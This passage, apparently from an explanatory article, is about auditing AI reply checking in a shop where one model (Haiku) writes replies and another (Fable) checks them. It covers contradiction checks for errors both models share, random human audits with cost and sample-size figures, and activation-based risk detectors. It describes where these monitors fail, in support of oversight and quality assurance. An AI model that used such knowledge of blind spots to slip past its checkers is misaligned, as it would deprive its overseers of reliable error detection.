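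For questions like that, Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for contradictions. The shop would ask each model separately whether "this table counts as used" is true and whether "this table counts as unused" is true. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and the shop can tell this without knowing the correct answer. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that pairs of models both accepted, depending on the data. But the check finds nothing if both models consistently call the table used, even if they are wrong. The shop must also pay for twice as many questions.

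### Auditing cases that nobody escalated

Only someone outside the loop can discover a mistake that Haiku and Fable consistently share. The simplest method is for people to check a random sample of replies that Fable approved and no customer disputed. In a sample of 400, the manager would expect about 8 errors if 2% of the replies are wrong and 24 if 6% are. With 24 errors, the margin of error is a little over two percentage points, small enough to distinguish the two error rates. At five minutes a case, the audit takes about 33 hours. At $30 an hour, it costs about $1,000, a small addition to the $19,500 that Fable's checks cost per million replies.

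The audit measures the problem but corrects hardly any of it directly. If a million replies included 60,000 wrong ones, the manager would have found 24 of them in a sample of 400. The benefit comes from using those 24 to rewrite the policy, test other checkers and retrain Haiku. Rare but serious errors need larger samples, since a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 replies will probably not appear among 400. The auditors may also disagree with each other on matters of taste. Two trained annotators in Awuni and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of items.

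Auditors can find more errors by choosing some cases for their estimated risk instead of at random. Gorbett and colleagues found that 5% to 18% of randomly chosen claims that two models had both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. They then trained a detector on the models' activations to rank the accepted claims by risk. Among the riskiest tenth, 31% to 48% were false. The detector needs labelled examples and access to the models' activations, which customers of Fable don't have, and it worked much less well on unfamiliar data. Auditors who use such a detector should still keep a separate random sample, because the riskiest cases don't give a fair estimate of the overall error rate and the detector may rank unfamiliar kinds of mistakes as low-risk.
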